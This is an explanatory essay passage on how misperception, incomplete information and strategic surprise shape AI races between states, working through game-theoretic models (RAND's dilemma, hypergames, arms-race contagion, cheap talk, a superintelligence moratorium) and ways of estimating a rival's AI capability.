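# Misperception and Strategic Surprise in AI Races Between States

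## The AI race and the beliefs states hold about each other

An AI race between states is a competition in which each government wants its country to have the most capable artificial intelligence before its rivals do. The United States and China are the main competitors. Companies do most of the development, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The governments support these companies, buy from them and decide whether to regulate them. The American government also restricts which advanced chips Chinese buyers can get. A company may know things about its newest model that its government does not, and it may have different plans for the model.

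The companies race to complete frontier training runs, the computations that produce models at or beyond the best existing capability. A developer connects many thousands of specialized chips and runs them for weeks or months, while a program keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its performance on the training material. The computing power this takes is called compute and is usually counted in operations or chips. Nobody knows exactly what the finished model can do until the developer tests it, so the developer finds out first, and a rival government finds out later or guesses.

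Much of the alarm about the race concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. Definitions of AGI vary, but here it means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lays out the argument that the first state to build such AI could end up dominant. AGI could do AI research and help build systems that do it even better. This cycle, called an "intelligence explosion", might run fast enough for one country to pull far ahead before its rival could respond. The leader might then be able to cancel its rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defense.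 A lead that lets a state impose its will on all rivals and keep that position is called a decisive strategic advantage.

According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon objects that countermeasures could protect a deterrent and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power by using it for specific tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes fail.

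While superintelligence remains hypothetical, no one can observe whether it would give a state a decisive advantage. But leaders may act on the belief that it would, whether or not they are right. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is disputed whether China's leaders share this view, or are racing to AGI at all.

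### What a state has to guess about its rival

A government in this position has to form a view of its rival's capabilities, its preferences and its action threshold.

Capabilities are what the rival's AI can do now and how quickly it is improving. An American official might believe that the best Chinese model is a year behind the best American one when the real gap is three months. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

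A rival's preferences are how it ranks the possible outcomes. The Chinese leadership, for example, might prefer that both countries hold back from superintelligence, or that China get it first. An American who assumes the latter will expect China to cheat on any agreement to hold back. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) distinguishes a state's motives from the situation it faces, and observes that when another state does something unwelcome, decision-makers usually think they have misread its motives. They may instead have misread its situation. For example, a Chinese company that suddenly doubles its training budget could be worried about a local competitor.

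A state's action threshold is the estimated probability of a rival's breakthrough at which it would sabotage or attack. Suppose that Chinese leaders would sabotage American data centers once they put the chance of an imminent American breakthrough at 30 percent, but Washington believes their threshold is 80 percent. Washington might then go ahead with a training run that it expected China to tolerate, and provoke the sabotage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, would require each side to know roughly what the other's threshold is. *Deterrence and Perception*, an older article, explains more generally that a threat can fail if the two sides disagree about how much it would hurt or how likely the threatening state is to carry it out.

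In the sabotage example, China's estimate of American progress triggers the attack, and that estimate can be wrong. So Washington has to guess what Beijing believes about American laboratories, as well as know what goes on inside them. This guess is a second-order belief, meaning what A thinks B believes about A. States seem to be rather bad at getting such beliefs right. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) proposes that actors who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others perceive those intentions accurately. Jervis quotes the historian Herbert Butterfield, who explains that you know you mean the other party no harm, and find it very hard to keep in mind that he can't see inside your head.

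### Being wrong and being unsure

A misperception is a false belief about another actor or about the situation. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) treats errors about capabilities and errors about intentions separately because they can lead to war in different ways, including military overconfidence, failed threats or appeasement, arms races, and failure to prepare.

Incomplete information differs from misperception in that players know which kinds of rival are possible and how likely each is, but not which kind they face. Suppose American analysts give a 30 percent chance that a Chinese laboratory has matched the best American model, and it has. If 30 percent was a fair reading of the evidence, the analysts were unsure but had not misperceived anything. It would have been a misperception if they had been certain that the laboratory was two years behind. In practice, an unsure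 government has reason to hedge and look for more information, while one that is confidently wrong sees no need to.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a state misperceived a situation or made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. Jervis notes that if someone gives an event a 90 percent chance of happening, its failure to happen once doesn't show that the judgment was wrong, and states rarely face the same situation often enough for anyone to check. A war doesn't prove that somebody misperceived, either. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of winning at 50 percent and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan's leaders accepted those odds because their military position was getting worse and they stood to gain influence over their neighbors.

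Incomplete information is a concept from game theory, which later parts of the subject also use. A game describes the players, what each can choose, and what each gets from every combination of choices. A payoff is the value a player places on an outcome. A best reply is the choice that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is making a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing its choice alone.

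Take two states that can each race or hold back. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, works with two ways in which each of them might rank the results:

| Outcome, for one of the states | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Best | Second |
| It races, the rival holds back | Second | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| It holds back, the rival races | Worst | Worst |

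The columns differ only in their top two rows. In the coordination game (which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt), each player's best reply is to match what the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, racing is the best reply whatever the other player does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual restraint.

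### The security dilemma

Two states may end up in an arms race even if neither wants to dominate the other. The cause is what Jervis and others call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Jervis's example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. The British often overlooked this. A data center that one country builds to avoid falling behind can look just as threatening to its rival. Rendall and colleagues expect the prospect of superintelligence to make the dilemma intense.

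The security dilemma is more severe when a state would suffer greatly from holding back while its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country had enough of a margin to live with a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. A government that believes the leader in AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage is in the advocates' position, because that belief leaves it no margin. Jervis adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match their actual vulnerability.

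Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* set out two opposed answers to whether a worried state should threaten or conciliate its rival. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarize both. In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival, expecting better behavior, but the rival gets frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild, and two countries with minor differences escalate to a confrontation, so the prescription is conciliation. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, expecting better behavior, but the rival takes them as weakness and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far, so the prescription is firmness from the start.

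The remedy under each model is a cause of war under the other, so applying the wrong remedy is dangerous. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis gives the example of Iran and North Korea. If security guarantees could satisfy such a state, sanctions and threats will probably make it want nuclear weapons more, because they confirm its view that the United States is a menace. Concessions to a state with wider ambitions would instead encourage it to demand more.

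The lecture notes list conditions for choosing between firmness and conciliation. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor. Conciliation may be safer with a state that has aggressive aims but sincerely thinks its claims are fair. It also matters whether the thing demanded is cumulative, meaning that whoever gets it can use it to take more. Advanced AI chips seem to fit that description, which favors firmness about them even if the rival's present aims are modest. But the choice depends mostly on what the rival wants. Jervis wrote in 1968 that the two camps in the Cold War argument differed less in their theories of international relations than in their views of Soviet intentions.

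In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera criticizes Jervis for never specifying what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes the spirals caused by the security dilemma. In these, a state knows that its precautions also threaten others but takes them anyway. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* likewise calls the dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model. If that is right, correcting false beliefs would stop some spirals but not others.

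### Seeing what one expects

The first hypothesis in Jervis's 1968 article is that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, so new evidence often fails to correct false beliefs about a rival quickly. The effect is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and when decision-makers are confident of the theory. Jervis cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognize playing cards with the colors reversed than ordinary ones, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones.

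Jervis thinks it can be reasonable to keep a belief despite contrary evidence, because nobody can interpret a fact without some theory, and an analyst who revised everything at each odd report would get nowhere. Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis doubts that he weighed the evidence more open-mindedly than the appeasers did. Still, Jervis thinks people err more often by clinging to a view than by dropping it too easily, and that they forget that evidence for their own view may fit another view equally well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading toward Norway and expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' course was consistent with that, but also with an invasion of Norway, which followed.

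Jervis also hypothesizes that states tend to see others as more hostile, more centralized and more coordinated than they are. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively, and each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders. Officials abroad could easily make the same mistake about AI companies by taking a product launch for a move by the government. Jervis also suggests that states find it hard to realize that a rival may be "playing an entirely different game".

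Jervis presents these claims as hypotheses. He supports them with historical cases and experiments on individuals, but warns that findings about individuals apply to organizations only with great care. His evidence that states overestimate hostility is that there seem to be more cases of this error than of underestimation. In his 1988 article, he concedes that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurate perceptions are when relations are good.

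### Strategic surprise

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates a state's core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. Langan Riekhof and Lin examine who causes the surprise or controls the new capability, who is surprised, how much it disrupts, and what response it calls for. The development must surprise a decision-maker responsible for policy in the area, not just the public. Surprise is possible even after warnings, because the people who receive them may think the event improbable or have more urgent things to deal with. Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that, because their definition requires a major response, policymakers partly decide for themselves whether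 a surprise was strategic.

A state can be surprised that a capability exists at all. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the hypothetical example of cold fusion, which would have overturned both what physicists believed about fusion and the economics of energy if it had worked. A state can also know that a capability is possible but misjudge when it will arrive. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it to, and this helped push the United States toward the hydrogen bomb. Or a state can be surprised by who has the capability. Americans had thought satellites were possible before Sputnik launched in 1957, but they were surprised that the supposedly backward Soviet Union launched one first. Within a year, the United States had set up a new research agency, ARPA, in response. Langan Riekhof and Lin also count the Chinese company DeepSeek's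 model release of early 2025 as a strategic surprise, because American policymakers had assumed that China couldn't produce competitive AI at scale.

An AI race could produce a training method that outsiders thought unworkable, AGI years before planners expected it, or a leading model from a laboratory that nobody was watching. A bomb test or satellite launch happens on a specific date, but CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. Two governments could then disagree about whether it had happened yet, and each would be planning for a different phase of the race.

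## How different beliefs change the game two states are playing

Whether two states race depends on what each stands to gain and lose, and on what each believes about the other's gains and losses. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND modeled the gains and losses for two countries trying to build AGI. Their model assumes that both countries see the situation the same way, which makes it a convenient starting point for adding false beliefs and seeing what changes.

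### The RAND model

Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster but gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that a cautious country comes first against an accelerating one. It is below one half.
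- c is the cost of the dangers that acceleration brings, such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers. Both countries pay it in full if either accelerates.

If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first.

If the rival is cautious, a country that is also cautious expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates instead, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference is G − c, where G = (0.5 − x)(A − B) is what the country gains from its better odds of coming first. Accelerating against a cautious rival is therefore the better choice if G is greater than c.

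If the rival accelerates, both countries will bear c whatever the first one does, so it can't avoid the danger by being cautious. Accelerating raises its odds of coming first from x to one half, which is again worth G. As long as coming first is better than coming second, accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if G exceeds c, and a coordination game if c exceeds G.

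The argument holds only if c is a fixed amount that one country's acceleration triggers in full, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If the second country's acceleration added more than G to c, that country would do better to stay cautious even against an accelerating rival, and the fear of falling behind would no longer be a reason to race.

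In a second version of the model, the countries keep developing AI in rounds until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI doesn't arrive with probability p, and the countries collect returns on their incremental progress instead. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout, mutual caution is stable when (1 − p)/p × (G − c) is smaller than the extra return per round that a country gets from being cautious rather than accelerating alone. Suppose G − c is 1, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the extra return from caution must exceed about 0.11 per round. If the chance is 50 percent, it must exceed 1. In such a dilemma, restraint is harder to sustain when countries believe AGI is close.

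The countries could also agree to be cautious and to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. But Abraham and colleagues point out that this punishment can work only if each country can detect the other's cheating. They list incomplete information and differing perceptions as separate extensions for future work.

### Two governments that misread each other

The next example keeps the RAND payoff structure but lets the two governments be wrong about each other. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from RAND. Let A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 3, so G = 0.25 × 8 = 2. Since c is greater than G, this is a coordination game. Each country gets 6 if both are cautious and 3 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 5 and its cautious rival gets 1.

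Washington doesn't know what Beijing will do. If Beijing accelerates, Washington gets 3 by accelerating too and 1 by being cautious. If Beijing is cautious, Washington gets 5 by accelerating and 6 by being cautious. Let q be the probability Washington assigns to Beijing accelerating. Washington's expected payoff is then 6 − 5q from caution and 5 − 2q from acceleration, so it does better to accelerate if q is above one third. In general, a country accelerates if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is above 1 − G/c. This threshold is lower when acceleration improves a country's odds more or the shared danger is smaller, so it takes less suspicion to start a race.

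Now suppose that both governments put c at 3, but each wrongly believes that the other puts it at 1. Each thinks, in other words, that the other doesn't take the danger seriously. Washington then sees the situation like this:

| Outcome | Washington's payoff | Beijing's payoff, as Washington believes | Beijing's payoff, as Beijing sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only Washington accelerates | 5 | 3 | 1 |
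| Only Beijing accelerates | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In the middle column, Beijing does better by accelerating no matter what Washington does. Washington is therefore sure that Beijing will accelerate, and its best reply is to accelerate too. Beijing reasons the same way about Washington, so both accelerate and each gets 3 when it could have had 6.

Each government then takes the other's move as proof that it was right. But Beijing would accelerate whether it was careless about the danger or afraid of Washington, and Washington can't tell which from the acceleration alone. Washington knows that it is only defending itself and, as Jervis observed of states generally, will tend to assume that Beijing knows this too, so carelessness or ambition will seem the obvious explanation for Beijing's acceleration.

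Trusting the rival more is a risky remedy. If Beijing put c at 1, but Washington thought it put c at 3 and would be cautious, Washington would hold back and get a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

Some evidence suggests that the superpowers made the suspicious mistake in the Cold War. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) challenged the usual view of the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, using a survey of the United States Senate, answers from people standing in for the Soviet elite, and public declarations by both sides. A later article, *The Nuclear Arms Race*, describes the alternative as a "Perceptual Dilemma". As in the example, both sides like mutual arms reductions best and disarming alone least, but each thinks that the other would most like to be the only one armed. The article adds surveys in which members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments estimated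 what Soviet and American leaders wanted.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Politicians might tell a surveyor that they prefer mutual disarmament because it sounds good, and the stand-ins might not have answered as Soviet leaders would have. The Australian and Israeli answers show how outsiders saw the superpowers, not what the superpowers wanted.

### Hypergames

Standard game theory usually assumes that all players are in the same game and know it. In 1977, P. G. Bennett proposed a generalization, called a hypergame, in which each player acts on its own version of the game. Trencsenyi (2025) connects this proposal with a complaint that standard models have too little to do with practice because they leave out the social context of decisions.

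*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) explains that each player has a perceptual game, which specifies who is playing, what each player can do, and how each player ranks the outcomes. A player can be wrong about any of these. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't know about scissors will think that paper can't lose. The survey compares this with a classic hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940. When such a mistake leads to an outcome the player didn't expect, hypergame theorists call it a strategic surprise. They use the term more broadly than Langan Riekhof and Lin do, since the outcome doesn't have to force anyone into a major response.

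In a first-level hypergame, no player realizes that the others may see a different game. At the second level, at least one player realizes this and thinks about which game the others see. At the third, a player considers what a rival believes about someone else's game, including the player's own. Hypergames can mathematically have any number of levels, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three because experiments suggest that people seldom reason further.

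An outcome of a first-level hypergame is stable if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own version of the game. The example of Washington and Beijing is a first-level hypergame. In each government's version, the other is bound to accelerate, so mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium in both versions and therefore the only stable outcome. If the two governments had understood each other, mutual caution would also have been stable.

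Each government predicted that both would accelerate, and both did, so nothing prompts either to reconsider. If Washington alone were mistaken, however, it would accelerate, expecting Beijing to do the same, while Beijing would be cautious, expecting caution from Washington. Both would be surprised, and Washington could learn from Beijing's restraint that it had misjudged Beijing. But Beijing would have a strong reason to accelerate as soon as it saw what Washington was doing. If it did so before Washington recognized its mistake, Washington's original prediction would appear to have been correct.

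Learning the rival's real view of the danger may not be enough to prevent a race. Suppose, in the same example, that Washington discovers that Beijing puts c at 3, but thinks Beijing still believes Washington puts c at 1. Washington will then expect Beijing to accelerate out of fear, and will accelerate itself. Both governments can know each other's real payoffs and still race, because neither knows that the other knows.

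Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, applied the idea to the Cold War. They considered the possibility that each side was acting mainly out of fear of the other, and asked why the resulting distrust was so hard to break. They argued that many bad decisions come from asking the wrong question rather than from incompetent analysis. In the example, the official correctly works out Washington's best reply to a reckless Beijing, but is working from a mistaken description of Beijing that someone else supplied.

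### Uncertain but consistent beliefs

The governments in that example were certain and wrong. In a Bayesian game, the standard model of incomplete information, they would be unsure. Each player has a type that its rival can't see, such as how much it fears an AI catastrophe. But all players agree on the odds of meeting each type, and each knows that the others agree.

Suppose that some governments put c at 1 and others put it at 3. Those that put it at 1 always accelerate. If there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is one of them, and governments that put c at 3 expect each other to be cautious, then those at 3 face a 20 percent chance of an accelerating rival. That is below the threshold of one third, so they stay cautious. If the chance were 40 percent, they would accelerate. Two governments that both put c at 3 could then race each other without either having misperceived anything.

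A small doubt about the rival is harmless here only because there are just two types, and the more fearful one won't accelerate unless its doubt is quite large. With a wider range of types, even a very small doubt can do harm.

### How a small doubt leads everyone to arm

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how this can happen. It is about weapons rather than AI, and builds on a thought experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Neither wants to shoot. But each may think that the other wants to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so on. Either may therefore fire first.

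In this model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that doesn't build while its rival does loses d. A government that builds bears a cost, which only it knows, and gets a small bonus if its rival doesn't build. The cost reflects the leader's preferences as well as the money spent. It is higher if the leader would rather spend the money on something else, and lower if the leader enjoys the prestige of new weapons. It is always less than d, so every government would rather build than be the only one without new weapons.

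A government whose cost is lower than the bonus is a committed racer, which will build regardless of what its rival does. All other governments are in a coordination game and would prefer that nobody built.

Suppose the loss d is 10, the bonus is 0.4, and the cost is spread evenly between 0 and 8 (these numbers are not from the article). Committed racers have a cost below 0.4, so they make up 5 percent of possible governments. A government that isn't committed therefore knows there is at least a 5 percent chance that its rival will build. By building, it would avoid a loss of 10 if the rival builds and collect 0.4 if the rival doesn't. This is worth at least 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.88 on average, so it will build if its cost is below 0.88.

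That brings the share of governments that build to 11 percent. Every government can work this out, so each now expects an 11 percent chance that its rival will build, which makes building worthwhile for any government with a cost below 1.46. The share rises to 18 percent, and repeating the reasoning raises it to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. The governments reason through all of this before either has built anything. An arms race is then certain, even though each knows there is a 95 percent chance that its rival would rather avoid one.

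Baliga and Sjöström call this contagion, and give a condition under which it reaches every government: F(k) × d is at least k for every possible cost k, where F(k) is the share of governments with a cost below k. F(k) × d is the loss a government with cost k would expect from not building if every government with a lower cost were building. When the condition holds, a race is certain as long as there are some committed racers, however rare.

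Contagion stops if there is a gap in the range of costs. Suppose that 5 percent of governments are committed racers, as before, but nearly all the others have costs between 4 and 8. The committed racers still make building worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.88, but hardly any have a cost that low, so the fear doesn't spread. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which had only "greedy" and "security-seeking" states. If greedy states are rare enough in that model, the others have no reason to arm.

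Contagion also requires distrust on both sides, so it can't happen if one government's cost is common knowledge, meaning that both governments know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. In the example with evenly spread costs, that government could safely stay unarmed if its cost was above 0.88, which would be the case 89 percent of the time. Its rival would know this and would also stay unarmed unless it was a committed racer.

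Jervis suggested in 1978 that if the spiral theory is right, this is partly because states don't understand it. The governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model understand it perfectly, and arm because they do. But they have to follow the reasoning a long way, eight steps in the example. If they stopped after three, they would put the chance of facing an armed rival at 27 percent rather than 100, and many would stay unarmed. Real governments may therefore be less prone to this kind of race than those in the model, though they can make mistakes that the model's governments can't.

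The model needs some care when applied to AI because it assumes that each government knows only its own cost and can't use it to estimate the other's. The danger from advanced AI would be shared, and both governments read much of the same research on it, so their costs may be related. Baliga and Sjöström think that a common influence on both sides' costs would probably not prevent contagion as long as governments still differed enough in other ways.

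### What cheap talk changes

The governments could try talking before they decide. Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send and don't bind the sender. It isn't obvious why such messages should help. Every government wants its rival not to build, whatever its own plans, so even a government committed to racing has a reason to claim that it is peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström show that simple honesty fails. If all the tougher governments said "Hawk" and all the milder ones said "Dove", a race would be certain. But they find a more complicated equilibrium in which talk does help. It involves three groups:

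- Normal governments have high costs. They say "Dove" and mean it.
- Very tough governments have the lowest costs, and include all the committed racers. They also say "Dove", but then build.
- Fairly tough governments are in between, and say "Hawk".

If both governments say "Hawk", neither builds, because each has shown that it isn't a committed racer. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", the normal governments don't build and the very tough ones do.

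No government can do better by sending a different message. A normal government would get into more arms races if it said "Hawk". A very tough government wants as many rivals as possible to stay unarmed, which it does best by passing for a normal one. A fairly tough government mostly wants to know what its rival will do, and saying "Hawk" lets it find out, because a rival that also says "Hawk" will stay unarmed and any other rival will arm.

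Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race in this equilibrium gets close to zero if committed racers are rare enough, but they may have to be very rare. With the numbers used above, including 5 percent committed racers, the article's equations imply that neither side builds 44 percent of the time, one side builds alone 24 percent of the time, and both build 32 percent of the time. Shrinking the bonus until only 1 percent are committed racers raises the chance that neither builds to only 65 percent. This is still much better than what happens when the same governments don't talk, since both are then certain to build.

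Peaceful governments sometimes get exploited in this equilibrium. According to Baliga and Sjöström, this happens in any cheap-talk equilibrium in which a race isn't certain. Their example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, without intending to keep to it.

Cheap talk can also fail if both governments expect to ignore the messages. Neither then has a reason to choose its messages carefully, and this is also an equilibrium. Talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma either, because each government already knows that the other will build. The result therefore depends on the bonus for building alone being small. Leaders who believe that the first state to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage think the bonus is enormous. Under the model, they have little reason to expect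 talks to help without some means of verification.

### A model of a moratorium on superintelligence

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a state's own interest to pause the development of superintelligence. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

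Two states each choose to race or pause, where pausing means putting safety first as far as possible. One of them wins. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the winner takes all. If the winner was racing, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe, in which both states lose C. The odds of winning depend on the capability gap between the states, whether each is racing, and a parameter σ for technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins, and a higher σ only makes it harder to predict which.

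These values determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, they play a coordination game. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the lagging one races to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the boundaries between worlds. Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. They race if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9 they pause. These boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 with more technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2), and to 0.8 and 5.9 with a smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7). The Subversion world requires a clear leader. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the original values of W and σ, it covers C from about 1.4 to 3.6.

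Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact that both states know. They leave to future work what happens if the states have different beliefs about C, or are unsure how far ahead or behind they are. But their boundaries show where misperception would matter. Suppose two equally capable states both put C at 5, which places them in the Trust world, but each thinks the other puts it at 1. Each will then expect the other to race, so it will race too. If they both put C at 10, they will pause regardless of what each thinks the other believes.

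The RAND model has no point beyond which beliefs about the rival stop mattering, because one state's caution does not reduce the danger once its rival accelerates. In the moratorium model, by contrast, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, that reduction is worth the likely defeat. Whether fear of a rival can justify racing therefore depends partly on how much one state can reduce the danger by itself, which is a technical question.

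Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control over AI as costly, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people think. They cite open letters by researchers, polls of Americans, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. The most recent government action they date is from May 2024. None of this evidence shows how governments think C compares with the benefits of winning. The outcome in the Trust world depends on what Washington and Beijing believe about each other's fears, which the evidence doesn't show either.

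### Limits of the models

Nobody has measured the payoffs in any of these models, and small changes to them can turn one game into another. In the worked example, a cautious country had a 25 percent chance of beating an accelerating one. At 10 percent, G would be 3.2 instead of 2. That is more than c, so the coordination game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and correcting the misperception would no longer prevent a race. Experts could easily disagree by that much about how far cutting corners speeds up AI development. Two governments could too, and each would then be in a different kind of game even if they agreed about everything else.

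Hypergame analysts usually rank outcomes rather than assigning them numerical values. Rankings are easier to defend, but they are not enough to calculate how much suspicion it would take to start a race.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct what their companies do. Suppose instead that both governments want to be cautious, but an American company accelerates for commercial reasons. If Beijing assumes that Washington is in control, it will conclude that Washington has chosen to race. Roussel and colleagues mention American elections as another complication, because a party that wants to stay in power may put short-term politics ahead of the country's long-term interest. Baliga and Sjöström point out that some people may want an arms race. Extremists in one country could riot to frighten the other country's leader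 into arming, hoping to raise tensions.

Another weakness of hypergames is that an analyst who is free to choose the states' beliefs can make almost any outcome look reasonable after the fact. If both states race, the analyst can say that each thought the other reckless, and if one holds back and suffers for it, that it thought the other peaceful. According to Trencsenyi and colleagues, hypergame theory began as a way of analyzing past conflicts.

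Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, tried to validate some of the theory's predictions with a case study of decisions in oil shipping. But one case can't show how often the theory would fail. A better test would use surveys like those of Plous, or internal documents, to find out what officials believe about a rival before a crisis, and then check whether those beliefs predict what the officials do.

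## Estimating how capable a rival's AI is

The models in the previous section assume that each state knows how its AI compares with its rival's. Real governments have to estimate this. They can count the chips, buildings, electricity and people that a rival uses to make AI. They can also test the AI models a rival has released, read the scores its companies publish, and send spies.

### Counting what goes into AI

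The number of advanced chips a rival owns or rents abroad puts a rough ceiling on its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that data centers elsewhere in Asia had been renting capacity to Chinese companies, and that the US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on this. An analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have missed that capacity, and even an analyst with a complete count wouldn't know what the rival was using the chips for.

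Data centers are hard to hide from satellites, and analysts can estimate their power use fairly well from their cooling equipment. But a building that trains new models looks much like one that answers customers' questions when seen from above. Training itself has also changed. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute. The share going to pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026. The share going to post-training, which refines the model afterward, rose from about 5 percent to 55 percent, so an analyst watching for one enormous pre-training run might be watching for the wrong thing.

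Electricity limits how many chips a country can run, and China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, thinks this is weak evidence of how capable China's AI is. Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and spare electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

A rival's AI talent is hard to estimate. Americans notice when a prominent researcher goes home to run a Chinese laboratory, but Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at such institutions in 2025. Headcounts can also make a rival look weaker than it is. DeepSeek, for example, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

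Scientific papers show what a country's researchers are working on, but companies often keep their best methods secret. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's AI Index, China accounts for 41 percent of top papers, while the United States leads by 50 to 30 in the number of models and has $285.9 billion in private investment. Readers of the same index could therefore disagree about who is ahead, depending on whether they trust papers or investment more.

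### When better algorithms stand in for chips

Inputs such as compute are an imperfect guide to how capable a rival's AI is. The same amount of compute produces more capability each year because developers find more efficient ways to train.

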